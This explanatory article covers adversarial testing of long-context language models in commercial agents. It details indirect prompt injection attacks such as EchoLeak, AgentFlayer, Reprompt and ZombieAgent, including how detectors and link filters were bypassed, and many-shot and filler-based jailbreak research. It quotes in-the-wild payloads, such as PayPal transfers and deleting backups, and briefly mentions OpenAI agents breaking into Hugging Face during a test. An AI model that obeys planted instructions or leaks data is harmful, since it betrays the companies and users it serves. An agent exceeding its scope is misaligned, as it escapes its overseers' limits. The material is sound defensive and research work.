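# Adversarial testing of long-context language models in commercial products

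## What is a long-context model, and what does adversarial testing look for?

A language model is a program that reads text and produces a continuation, such as an answer, a summary or code. A long-context model can read a very large amount of text at once, which in late 2026 usually means about a million tokens (words or parts of words). Companies use these models to compare contracts and work through case files, and many also let the model search their records and operate other software. Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means attacking such a system, by hand or automatically, to find and measure its failures.

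### Tokens and the context window

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a single character or a whole word, and long words are split into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters for Gemini models, and 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. Other developers use different vocabularies, so the number of tokens in the same contract varies somewhat between models.

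A model's context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that it can take into account at once. Instructions, documents, results from other software and the conversation so far all count towards it, and text outside the window has no effect on the answer.

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes context windows growing during 2023 from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million, enough for several novels or a large body of code. The leading models of late 2026 accept about a tenth of that, and windows have not grown steadily in between. Google's *Long context* guide mentions a 2-million-token window for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much older model, while its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) give 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Argon, its current frontier model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists one million tokens for all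 four models in its latest line-up, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to the cheap Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input; the remaining 128,000 equal the model's maximum output. Some models have smaller windows, such as Grok 4.6 with 500,000 tokens, according to xAI's *Grok 4.6 on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026).

By Google's ratio, a million tokens come to between 600,000 and 800,000 English words. SiliconANGLE (2026) translated the figure into up to 1,500 pages.

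Long context windows are also no longer limited to expensive models. OpenAI's *Compare models* page lists the same 1,050,000-token window for a model at a fifth of Astra's price. Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* announces that the company has dropped its surcharge for long inputs. The input for a 900,000-token request to Opus 4.6 now costs $4.50, the same rate per token as a short one. As prices have fallen, developers have changed how they work. They used to keep inputs short by summarising old material, retrieving only the relevant passages, or filtering text out. Google now advises its customers to start by putting everything into the window. This affects security because a good deal of text that nobody at the developer's company has read now goes straight to the model.

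### What fills the window in a business product

A hypothetical maker of industrial pumps has given its purchasing department an assistant built on a language model. The assistant can read suppliers' bids, search past contracts, and send email. An employee asks it to compare six bids for motor castings with what the company paid last time, and to email a shortlist to the purchasing committee.

The prompt is the text the model reads to respond, and it comes from many sources. The company and page counts below are fictional. The conversion to tokens uses a rate of 1,500 pages per million tokens.

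| Part of the prompt | Who wrote it | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions: how to behave, which tools exist, what purchasing policy requires | The developer, which trained the model, and the deployer, which built the assistant | 4,000 |
| The request | The employee | 100 |
| Six bids of 80 pages each | The suppliers | 320,000 |
| Twelve past contracts of 15 pages each, from the archive | The company and its earlier suppliers | 120,000 |
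| Earlier conversation and the model's own working notes | The employee and the model | 16,000 |

All of this text takes up less than half of a million-token window. The bids make up about 70 per cent of the text, and every bidder has a financial stake in the outcome. The standing instructions and the request together make up less than one per cent.

OpenAI offers plugins that link GPT-6 Astra to business applications such as Power BI, which companies use to analyse their data, and Navan, which handles travel and expenses. A link that lets a model read from or write to a business system is called a connector. Anthropic suggests filling the context window with thousands of pages of contracts, or with the complete record of a long-running agent's work.

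The purchasing assistant is an agent, a language model that works through a task in several steps and acts by calling tools. A tool call is the model's request for other software to do something, such as search files or send an email. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind technical report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe the loop used for their own agents. The software runs the model on all the input accumulated so far, executes the tool call in the output, appends the result to the input, and runs the model again. In the purchasing example, the first pass ends in a search of the archive. The second starts with the contracts added to the prompt, and a later one ends in a call to the email tool. Unless the software trims the prompt, the model processes all six bids again on every pass, so a sentence on page 60 of one bid is still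 present when the model chooses whom to email and what to attach.

The programmer handles the parts in the table as separate messages with labels such as "system" and "user", but the model receives them as one continuous text. FriendliAI's *Models Overview* reproduces sample code for Gemma 4, a Google model, in which a template combines the labelled messages into this text. Markers in the text show where each message begins. During training, the model learns to give more weight to what follows some markers than to what follows others, and it distinguishes instructions from documents only through this learned tendency.

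Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A well-written database program sends them through different channels, so a customer who types a command into the address field changes only the address. A language model receives both instructions and data as ordinary language through a single channel.

Work on many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills the prompt with a long invented dialogue, gave an early sign that models did not follow the markers strictly. Anil and colleagues tested models from 2023 by swapping the labels for user and assistant, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". The attack still worked with enough invented exchanges, and the model's internal representations of the substitute labels gradually came to resemble those of the real ones. Developers have since trained their models to follow an instruction hierarchy,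 in which the deployer's instructions outrank the user's and both outrank whatever a tool returns. This has helped but has not solved the problem. Kurakin and colleagues describe how, in 2025, an attacking model trained by trial and error still got GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 to follow planted instructions, although both had such hierarchies built in.

### Who attacks, and who comes to harm

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. For example, an employee jailbreaks the purchasing assistant by coaxing it into forging an invoice, which its developer trained it to refuse to do. This harms whoever pays the invoice, and also the companies whose product forged it.

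In an indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user plants an instruction in material the model will read. For example, a supplier might put a sentence addressed to the assistant into its bid. When an employee asks for an ordinary comparison of the bids, the model reads that sentence and treats it as an instruction, which harms the company and the rival bidders. Something similar has already happened in academic publishing. Kurakin and colleagues note that authors have inserted instructions into their papers asking any language model that reviews them for a favourable verdict.

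Jailbreaks and prompt injections share some techniques, but Kurakin and colleagues treat them as fundamentally different problems, and for a deployer they are. After a jailbreak, the deployer can check the logs to see who typed what and close that person's account, but after an injection, the user in the logs is a loyal employee who made a reasonable request. The injected instruction, meaning the text that the third party planted, may also look harmless. For example, an assistant in a purchasing department should email a copy of an old contract when the head of purchasing asks, but the same request is an attack when it comes from a supplier. Training a model to refuse harmful requests therefore gives little protection against such injections.

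*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full description of indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to override a product's instructions or make it reveal them. People already knew that text from the web could accidentally turn a search chatbot hostile. Greshake and colleagues showed what an attacker could do with such text deliberately. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, on code-completion tools, and on applications they had built for the experiment. Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page on screen, and instructions on that page affected the model even when the user could not see them.

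They compared a model processing untrusted text to a computer running a stranger's code, and most of their taxonomy follows from this comparison. An attacker can plant the text where a search will find it, send it by email, trick a user into pasting it, or hide it in an image. A short injected instruction can also direct the model to fetch a longer one. A supplier's bid resembles the email route, except that the company has asked for the document and must read it.

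Greshake and colleagues sorted the threats by the attacker's purpose because purposes change more slowly than techniques. Several of these threats apply directly to the pump company. An injected instruction could make the assistant send out rivals' prices from the archive (theft of information), describe one bid more favorably than it deserves (manipulated content), or stop working on the day of a deadline (loss of service). It could also copy itself into outgoing email and spread to other companies' assistants, like a computer worm. The attacker may not have to spell out the steps, because in some demonstrations the model worked them out after being given only the goal. Injecting instructions takes little technical skill or money compared with earlier attacks on machine-learning systems.

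The demonstrations were qualitative. They showed that each attack was possible against the products of early 2023 but did not measure how often it would succeed. According to Kurakin and colleagues, fixed, pre-written injections had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. Attackers who revise their text based on the model's responses still succeed.

Researchers define "prompt injection" differently. Greshake and colleagues use the term for attempts to override a product's instructions, whether by the user or by a third party, and call the third-party kind "indirect". Kurakin and colleagues use the term only for the third-party kind.

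### What adversarial testing looks for

Ordinary quality testing measures how often a system goes wrong in normal use. The pump company might have its assistant summarise 1,000 old bids, then compare the results with summaries written by its own staff. If five of the assistant's summaries contain a serious error, the company can expect about five in the next thousand, as long as the new bids resemble the old ones.

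An attacker breaks that condition. A dishonest supplier looks for wording that makes the assistant fail, rather than submitting a typical bid, and can reuse that wording once it works. So a failure that turns up in one of 100,000 normal documents, which a quality tester would sensibly ignore, can be the one an attacker exploits. How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the effort put into the search. Kurakin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve defences against attacks of this sort. Pre-written attacks had almost never succeeded against them. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the attacks in response to each failure, the success rate rose above 90 per cent.

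An adversarial tester therefore starts with a goal an attacker would have and tries to achieve it. For the purchasing assistant, the goals might include getting a past contract sent to an outside address or moving the most expensive bid to the top of the shortlist. Each goal needs a more precise definition than "the assistant behaved oddly", so that two people looking at the same run would agree on whether the attack had succeeded.

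The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Kurakin and colleagues, for example, wrote 100 scenarios, each with a task for the model and an unrelated goal for the attacker. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the model to record someone's vital signs with a health-tracking tool. The goal is deliberately harmless so that a model cannot resist simply by recognising a crime, and the test isolates whether it keeps to the user's instructions. The researchers place the attacker's text in the result of the last tool call and score the model's next turn. The attack succeeds only if the model calls the tool the attacker wanted, with every number exactly right and nearly identical wording, so a model that gets one number wrong counts as having resisted. The attack success rate means little without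 the number of attempts the attacker had in each scenario, since a model that resists one attempt may fail on the fiftieth.

Results also depend on whether the tester attacked the model or the whole product. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google places around its Gemini models to measure the models alone. A deployer cares about the whole product, including filters, permissions and connectors, which can score higher or lower than the model alone. Developers test whole systems too. Before the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the system and strengthening it against real attacks. That work cannot cover the pump company's archive or email permissions, which exist only in its own product.

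## Why does a successful attack cost more inside a business process?

A chatbot with no connectors can give its user a wrong or offensive answer, and the damage usually ends there unless the user acts on the answer. The pump company's purchasing assistant works under an account that can open the contract archive and send email in the company's name. If an instruction injected into a bid gets the model to do either, the archive or mail server lets the request through because it checks whether the account has permission, not who wrote the instruction.

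A supplier whose injected sentence succeeds can use the company's permissions without stealing a password. It can obtain records it could not otherwise open, such as a rival's prices, and trigger actions it could not otherwise take, such as changing a customer's contact details. The same sentence would do much less harm in a chatbot that can only generate text.

### Three conditions for data theft

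Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", has given a short test for whether an attacker can steal data through an agent. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
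- the ability to communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry data out

The purchasing assistant has all three, through the contract archive, the suppliers' bids and the email tool. The employee who asked it to compare six bids needed it to have all three.

Removing the email tool would not necessarily stop data from leaving the company. A web address can contain extra text after the name of the site, and whoever runs the site can read that text in the server's log. If the model writes an address that includes the price from an old contract, the price leaves the company as soon as the employee clicks the link. If the address belongs to an image, the browser may load it without a click. Willison lists links and images as possible ways for data to leave, along with any tool that can make a web request.

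A single connector can also meet all three conditions. A mailbox holds private messages, accepts text from anyone who has the address, and can send replies. Willison's other example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It could read public comments that an attacker might have written, open private code, and publish what it found there in proposed changes.

By June 2025 Willison had seen this kind of theft demonstrated against more than a dozen products, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Slack, Amazon Q and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data left the product. After such a fix, the model could still follow an injected instruction, but it could not send the stolen data to the attacker. When a company connects tools from several suppliers itself, no single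 vendor can block every route.

Willison's test covers only data theft. An assistant that cannot send data out can still rank a dishonest bid first or overwrite a record. Researchers have also demonstrated harms of this kind in Salesforce and Gemini.

### EchoLeak

The best-documented theft of this sort is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers that answers questions by searching the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and, by Willison's account, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. After the fix, one of them, Ravia (2025), described the attack in detail in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*.

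The attack began with an email to an employee, and the email could come from any address. Microsoft ran a detector to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers worded their instructions as if they were meant for the employee, without mentioning AI or Copilot, and the detector let the email through.

Copilot then had to find the email. For each question, it searches for passages that seem relevant rather than reading the whole mailbox, and the attacker cannot know what the employee will ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with many sections, each headed with an ordinary office subject such as onboarding or leave, and repeated the instructions in every section. They expected the search software to split a long email into separately indexed pieces, so that one message could match many questions. They did not know the details of Copilot's search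 engine, but in their tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

Once the email was in the context window, its instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to fetch things for it.

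The remaining obstacles were ordinary web security measures. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link. The researchers wrote the link in another notation, and the attack then worked if the employee clicked. They next replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images without a click. Copilot's page allowed images only from a list of approved addresses, so the researchers searched the list for a service that would pass a request on to another site. They found one in SharePoint, but the employee had to accept an invitation before it would work. They also found one in Teams that needed no action from the employee.

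Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click". The employee still has to use Copilot, but an ordinary question is enough. The malicious email also contained an instruction to its "recipient" never to refer to it, so the answer might not have listed it as a source.

The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the result as a complete failure of the system's isolation mechanisms. That is a fair description of the outcome, but the attack required several separate gaps. If the Teams service had not forwarded requests, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link or accept an invitation. Only the gap in the detector and the model's compliance with the email's instructions were specific to AI, and Microsoft could fix the rest like any other web flaw.

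An attacker could take anything in Copilot's context window at that moment, including the chat history, the documents and messages Copilot had fetched, and preloaded details such as the user's and organisation's names. The window did not automatically include every file the employee could open, so how much an attacker could steal depended partly on how much text the product loaded to answer a question. If a product fills a million-token window, an attacker can steal more with one successful instruction.

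Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, according to Information Security Buzz, and customers did not have to do anything. On 11 June it published an advisory, numbered CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In a one-sentence description, included in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft attributes the flaw to "Ai command injection" and gives its effect as the disclosure of information over a network. Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker needed no account and no action by the user. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both organisations agreed on how easy the attack was and how badly it compromised confidentiality, but Microsoft scored it higher because it judged that the damage could spread beyond the faulty component and slightly affect the integrity of data.

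Nobody is known to have suffered a loss. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on 14 June, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Customers have to rely on Microsoft's statement because the flaw and most of the evidence were on its servers. Ravia also writes that no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the attack, though his company sells protection against such attacks and so had a commercial interest in that claim.

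### Zenity's demonstrations

EchoLeak affected one product. In August 2025, another security company, Zenity, showed related attacks on several products at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas, under the collective name AgentFlayer (Zenity Labs, 2025). The table combines information from SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* and Zenity Labs' own summary, *AgentFlayer*.

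| Product | Where the attacker put the text | What the researchers reached | Was it fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT connected to Google Drive | A file shared with the victim | API keys (passwords that programs use) stored in the victim's Drive | Yes, according to Zenity |
| Customer-service agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio | The agent's public-facing channel | A company's customer database | Yes, according to Zenity |
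| Cursor, a programming assistant, connected to the task tracker Jira | A Jira ticket | A developer's login credentials | No: "won't fix", according to Zenity |
| Salesforce Einstein | A customer-support case | The email addresses in customer records | Yes, on 11 July 2025, according to Salesforce |
| Google Gemini | An email or calendar invitation | The answer shown to the user, which gave the attacker's bank account as a customer's | Yes, through new layered defences, according to Google |

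These were demonstrations by researchers, and Zenity names no company that lost data or money through them. For Copilot Studio, the researchers built a replica of a customer-service agent used by the consulting firm McKinsey and connected it to a Salesforce test environment, according to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*. Zenity also found more than 3,000 Copilot Studio agents that interacted with the internet, and hundreds of Salesforce and Jira installations that automatically turned incoming messages into cases or tickets. These systems had a similar entry point, but how many were vulnerable also depends on what each agent could read and do.

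The Salesforce attack shows how much depends on the choices of the company using the product. Salesforce had designed Einstein, an assistant for its customer database, with injections in mind. Unlike most agents, Einstein showed the result of a tool call on the employee's screen without passing it through the model, so an instruction in a customer's record should have had no effect.

Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* describes a way around this. The tool's result stayed in the conversation, and the model read it when the employee asked a follow-up question. The researchers submitted support cases whose subject lines contained instructions for the model to follow when that question came. A subject line could hold only 255 characters, so they spread the instructions over four cases. Einstein displayed only the first three records of a result, so the planted cases could be further down the list, where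 the employee wouldn't see them. When an employee asked for the open cases and then asked what the first one was about, Einstein replaced every customer's contact details with an address chosen by the attacker. The company's messages to its customers would then have gone to the attacker.

Einstein could not change customer records as delivered, because it came with no tool for doing so. The demonstration assumed that the customer had added one, which took two clicks. The attacker needs this tool, although the employee who asks about the first case does not. In many companies anyone can submit a support case by email or through a web form, so adding the tool would have given strangers a way to change customer records.

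The two companies give different accounts of the fix. Zenity Labs writes that Salesforce gave no date for a fix and that the attack "still works". Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025 and tested the fix. Zenity's account is undated, so both statements may have been true when they were made.

### Reprompt

Reprompt, an attack that the security company Varonis disclosed in January 2026, affected Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, but not Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product in the EchoLeak case. The victim had to click one link, which led to Microsoft's real Copilot site.

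Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains that a link to Copilot can include a question, which Copilot answers as soon as the page opens, as if the user had typed it. An attacker could therefore write the user's first prompt. Copilot had a safeguard that removed sensitive details from only the first web request, so the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request still contained the details. The attacker's server then replied with a further instruction, Copilot answered it in its next request, and this exchange continued even after the victim had closed the chat.

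Through this exchange, Varonis could obtain the user's name, location and a summary of their last conversation. The company writes that an attacker could also have asked which files the user had opened that day. The attacker could choose each question based on the previous answer. Someone who inspected the original link would have seen only the first instruction, not the ones the server would send later.

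According to BeyondMachines, Varonis reported the flaw on 31 August 2025 and Microsoft patched it on 13 January 2026, four and a half months later. Varonis mentions no victims. Companies whose employees used only the business product were safe from this attack, but an employee who had discussed company matters in a personal Copilot account could have exposed that information.

In the same week, The Hacker News listed recent flaws in Gemini Enterprise, Slack AI, Notion AI, Claude Cowork and other products. Several resembled Reprompt in that untrusted text could cause the product to send private data to an outside address. ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT, would have worked even under a rule against adding data to web addresses. The attacker supplied a fixed list of addresses, one for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening them in order.

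### Attacks found in use

Researchers found all of these flaws by looking for them, usually on accounts and systems they controlled. There is less evidence of what criminals do. In August 2025, SecurityWeek asked Google about Zenity's work, and Google replied that prompt injection was largely a subject of academic research and that attackers rarely used it.

In April 2026 Google reported on a search of the public web for injected instructions. It used Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. The researchers first searched for familiar phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Most pages containing these phrases were articles about prompt injection, so the researchers had Gemini judge whether the suspicious text belonged on the page, and people then checked the results.

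Many of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as one for an AI assistant to tweet like a bird. Others were meant to make assistants recommend the site owner's business or to keep them away from the site. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were commands to delete the files on the user's computer, which Google thought were unlikely to work. Google found hardly any of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

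Detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google does not give the underlying count, so the increase could reflect a small number of pages, and it compares only two points three months apart. The search would also have missed most of social media and instructions with unfamiliar wording. More importantly for the pump company, it did not cover email or private documents such as bids, which is where a dishonest supplier would put its instruction.

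The security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live websites in the same month. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* treats them as proof that attackers are actively using the technique. One contained step-by-step instructions for any AI agent reading the page to send $5,000 through PayPal. Another included a command to delete what appears to be a backup folder, and a third tried to redirect payments to a donation link.

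The rest of the collection is more mixed. One site asked assistants to credit its owner and to keep mentioning cows, and another asked for a poem about corn. An instruction that demanded a secret API key may have been part of an exercise, because it mentioned a "flag", the usual name for the hidden text that contestants look for in hacking competitions. Sewani names no victim and describes no case in which an agent carried out the instruction. He found similar wording on several sites and takes this as a sign of organised tools. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

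Both reports count attempts, so they give little information about losses. As Sewani himself points out, an instruction to send $5,000 has no effect on an assistant that can only summarise pages. A successful theft could also go unnoticed. In the EchoLeak attack, even Copilot's answer would not have mentioned the email that caused the leak. The lack of named victims is therefore only weak evidence that serious attacks were still rare in early 2026.

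In 2026, AI companies' own agents exceeded their scope in several incidents, such as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. These incidents belong to a different category because no outsider had planted an instruction.

### How many companies are exposed

More companies are giving agents this kind of access. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were extending agents beyond a trial, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so it benefits when they believe their competitors are moving quickly.

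The US Census Bureau, which has no commercial interest in AI, asks businesses of all sizes whether they use it. The share answering yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. The bureau's question is broader than McKinsey's, and it counts even a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters, where an injected instruction could do little damage.

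Only 29 per cent of organisations in a Cisco survey said they were prepared to secure agents. Cisco sells security products, so it benefits from a low number. The survey also measures confidence, and organisations may be more or less protected than they think. For example, a company that has never tested its assistant may feel well prepared.

None of these surveys asked whether a firm's agents meet Willison's three conditions. They show that the number of possible targets is growing, but not how many of them an outsider could reach.

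### Expected loss

A company can estimate how many breaches to expect by multiplying the number of outside messages its assistant reads by the share that are malicious, and then by the share of malicious messages that succeed.

Suppose an assistant reads 200,000 outside messages a month and one in 10,000 contains an attack. If 1 per cent of those 20 attacks succeed, the company can expect 0.2 breaches a month, or 2.4 a year. These numbers are invented, and the yearly figure is an average over many such years, not the chance of at least one breach in a given year.

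Breaches increase in proportion to the number of messages, so even a model that resists 99 attacks in 100, and might do well in a comparison of models, can be breached many times. The cost of each breach depends on what the assistant can access. The next table assumes that a breach exposes every record the assistant can access and that each exposed record costs the company $5.

| Outside messages a month | Attacks that succeed | Records within reach | Expected breaches a year | Expected loss a year |
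|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 2.4 | $24,000 |
| 600,000 | 1% | 2,000 | 7.2 | $72,000 |
| 200,000 | 1% | 200,000 | 2.4 | $2,400,000 |
| 600,000 | 1% | 200,000 | 7.2 | $7,200,000 |
| 600,000 | 0.1% | 200,000 | 0.72 | $720,000 |

The expected loss grows 300-fold across the first four rows, although the model is equally robust in all of them. In the last row, the company has switched to a model that resists attacks ten times as well. It still expects to lose 30 times as much as in the first row, because it has since connected the assistant to its full customer database and given it more mail to read.

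The assumption about records is pessimistic. The EchoLeak attack could take only what Copilot had loaded at the time, and a limit on how many records the assistant can open per request would similarly restrict what an attack could take. For actions, the number of records may matter less than the limits on what the assistant can do. An assistant that can approve payments of up to $50,000 exposes the company to a larger potential loss than one limited to $500, even if both read the same files.

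The multiplication also wrongly treats its factors as independent and constant. Attackers reuse wording that works, so breaches tend to cluster and the success rate can jump from one week to the next. The share of malicious messages also varies. Google's researchers observe that attackers weigh the cost of an attack against the potential gain, so a company whose assistant can reach 200,000 records should expect more attacks than it did when the assistant could reach 2,000.

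## How can a very long prompt weaken a model's refusals?

The success rate of attacks on a model can change with the length of the prompt, so testers who try only short inputs may misjudge an assistant that reads hundreds of pages. Most of the evidence comes from jailbreaks. Some attackers fill the prompt with examples of the behaviour they want, while others surround a harmful request with harmless text. Researchers disagree about how much of the effect comes from the examples and how much from the length itself.

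### Many-shot jailbreaking

A language model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. If a prompt lists twenty customer complaints, each followed by the department that should handle it, the model will usually name a suitable department for the twenty-first. Many-shot jailbreaking depends on this ability. The attacker invents a dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then puts the real question at the end, and the model continues the pattern by answering it.

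Anil and colleagues generated these dialogues with another model that followed instructions but had not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs and sent everything as a single message. The basic version of the attack needed API access to the model, because websites such as ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert an invented conversation history.

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023. In some tests, the researchers asked for help with deception, discrimination, violence or regulated goods. In others, they asked yes-or-no questions from a personality test, where the undesirable answer indicated traits such as psychopathy. In the rest, the questions were harmless, and the examples showed an assistant replying with insults. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. On the requests for harmful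 help, the success rate was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the length of the longest prompts tested. The researchers also put the personality questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the undesirable answers.

The examples did not have to match the topic of the final question. When the question concerned deception, a mix of examples from all the other harmful categories worked about as well as examples of deception. Examples drawn only from the discrimination category did not work. An attacker who wants dangerous instructions therefore doesn't need similar instructions to start with, as long as the examples are varied.

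### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the effect of adding examples followed a simple formula:

−E[log P] = C·n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of examples in the prompt, and P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after reading them. E means the average over many questions, and log is the natural logarithm. The left-hand side is the average negative log-probability, which is zero when the harmful answer is certain and grows as the answer becomes less likely. K is a floor that this value approaches but never goes below as the attacker adds examples. C sets how far above K the value starts, and α sets how quickly it falls with each further example.

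The next table uses invented constants, with K set to zero. In the first column of results, C is 4 and α is 0.5. At four examples the formula gives 4 ÷ √4 = 2, and e^(−2) is about 14 per cent.

| Examples | C = 4, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 4, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 2% | 6% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 49% |

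These percentages are geometric means, because the formula averages logarithms. A few questions on which the model almost never gives the harmful answer can pull a geometric mean well below the ordinary average. The formula also uses the probability of one exact answer. That probability is close to the success rate for a yes-or-no question, but it is tiny for a paragraph of instructions, even if the model is certain to comply in some form.

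Doubling C moves every result down by one row, so the attacker needs four times as many examples to get the same probability. Halving α weakens the attack much more, raising the number of examples needed to reach 61 per cent from 64 to 4,096.

Safety training had the weaker of these effects, raising C but leaving α roughly unchanged. The researchers found this by fitting the formula repeatedly while training models, both on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. They got the same result when they trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. A harmful request with no examples became less likely to succeed, but adding examples still helped the attacker at the same rate.

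Raising C may be enough to protect a model with a small context window, because the attacker runs out of space for examples. But a million-token window has room for about 4,000 examples of 250 tokens each. Attackers can also lower C again by combining the examples with another jailbreak. One such combination raised the success rate at every length the researchers tried.

Two other findings made the problem look hard to fix. In the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had a higher power-law exponent α, so they learned the harmful pattern from fewer examples. Models also followed power laws when learning harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. Stopping a model from learning from its prompt would therefore risk removing an ability that customers use.

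In one test, changing the prompt worked better than training as a defense. The attack succeeded 61 per cent of the time when the prompt contained 205 examples and the request came from the deception category. When the researchers put a written warning before and after the user's text, the success rate fell to 2 per cent. Adding examples of refusals instead reduced it only to 54 per cent. The researchers did not establish how many legitimate requests a model would mishandle with the warnings in place.

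### Are the examples or the length responsible?

Adding examples to a prompt also makes it longer, so either change could explain these results. To separate the two, Kim, Lee and colleagues filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of material (*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, 2025). They tested several sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using 50 requests that models refused when asked directly. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was harmful.

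In one comparison, which kept every prompt at full length, a sixteenfold difference in the number of examples had little effect. The attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 70B (70 billion parameters) in 88 per cent of cases with 128 long examples, 85 per cent with 512 medium-length ones and 80 per cent with 2,048 short ones.

The researchers then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, essays, or *lorem ipsum*, a meaningless placeholder text. On the Llama 3.1 models, *lorem ipsum* often worked at least as well as the harmful examples. Repeating a single harmless exchange hundreds of times also worked. Kim and colleagues concluded that length was the main factor.

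However, all the tests with harmless or meaningless filler began with a jailbreak instruction, which told the model that its safety rules had been switched off. The filler made this jailbreak more effective, but the experiments do not show that filler would work alone. Harmful examples worked on some models without that instruction. At full length, they succeeded in 78 per cent of cases against Llama 3.1 70B and 92 per cent against Qwen 2.5 7B when the prompt began with an ordinary request to be helpful instead.

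Other models hardly responded to length. Llama 3.1 8B resisted every full-length prompt of harmful examples, whichever instruction came first. Meta had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because the attacks worked on the larger model in the same family. Under a jailbreak instruction, the attack success rate often peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and on some models rose sharply again near 128,000. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, filling the prompt with essays raised the success rate from 16 to 49 per cent at first, but reduced it to below 1 per cent at the greatest length tested.

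Kim and colleagues also found a weakness in the measure behind the power law. As they added examples on Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful answer became steadily more probable, but the model still refused almost every time. A smooth curve can therefore show that examples have an effect without showing when, or whether, a model will start to comply.

### Harmless text around a harmful request

An attacker can also leave out both the examples and the jailbreak instruction. In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) took 80 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful test requests. They had a small model write encyclopaedia-style passages about a few keywords from each request, then placed the passages after the request. For example, several pages on the history of computing might follow a request about breaking into computers. The added text was harmless, so a detector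 that looks for suspicious passages could flag little besides the request.

The success rate rose from 23.7 to 58.8 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 23.7 to 42.5 per cent on Qwen 2.5 7B. It rose less on Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 23 to 29 per cent. Many-shot prompts succeeded more often on Gemini, at 50 per cent, but less often on the other models.

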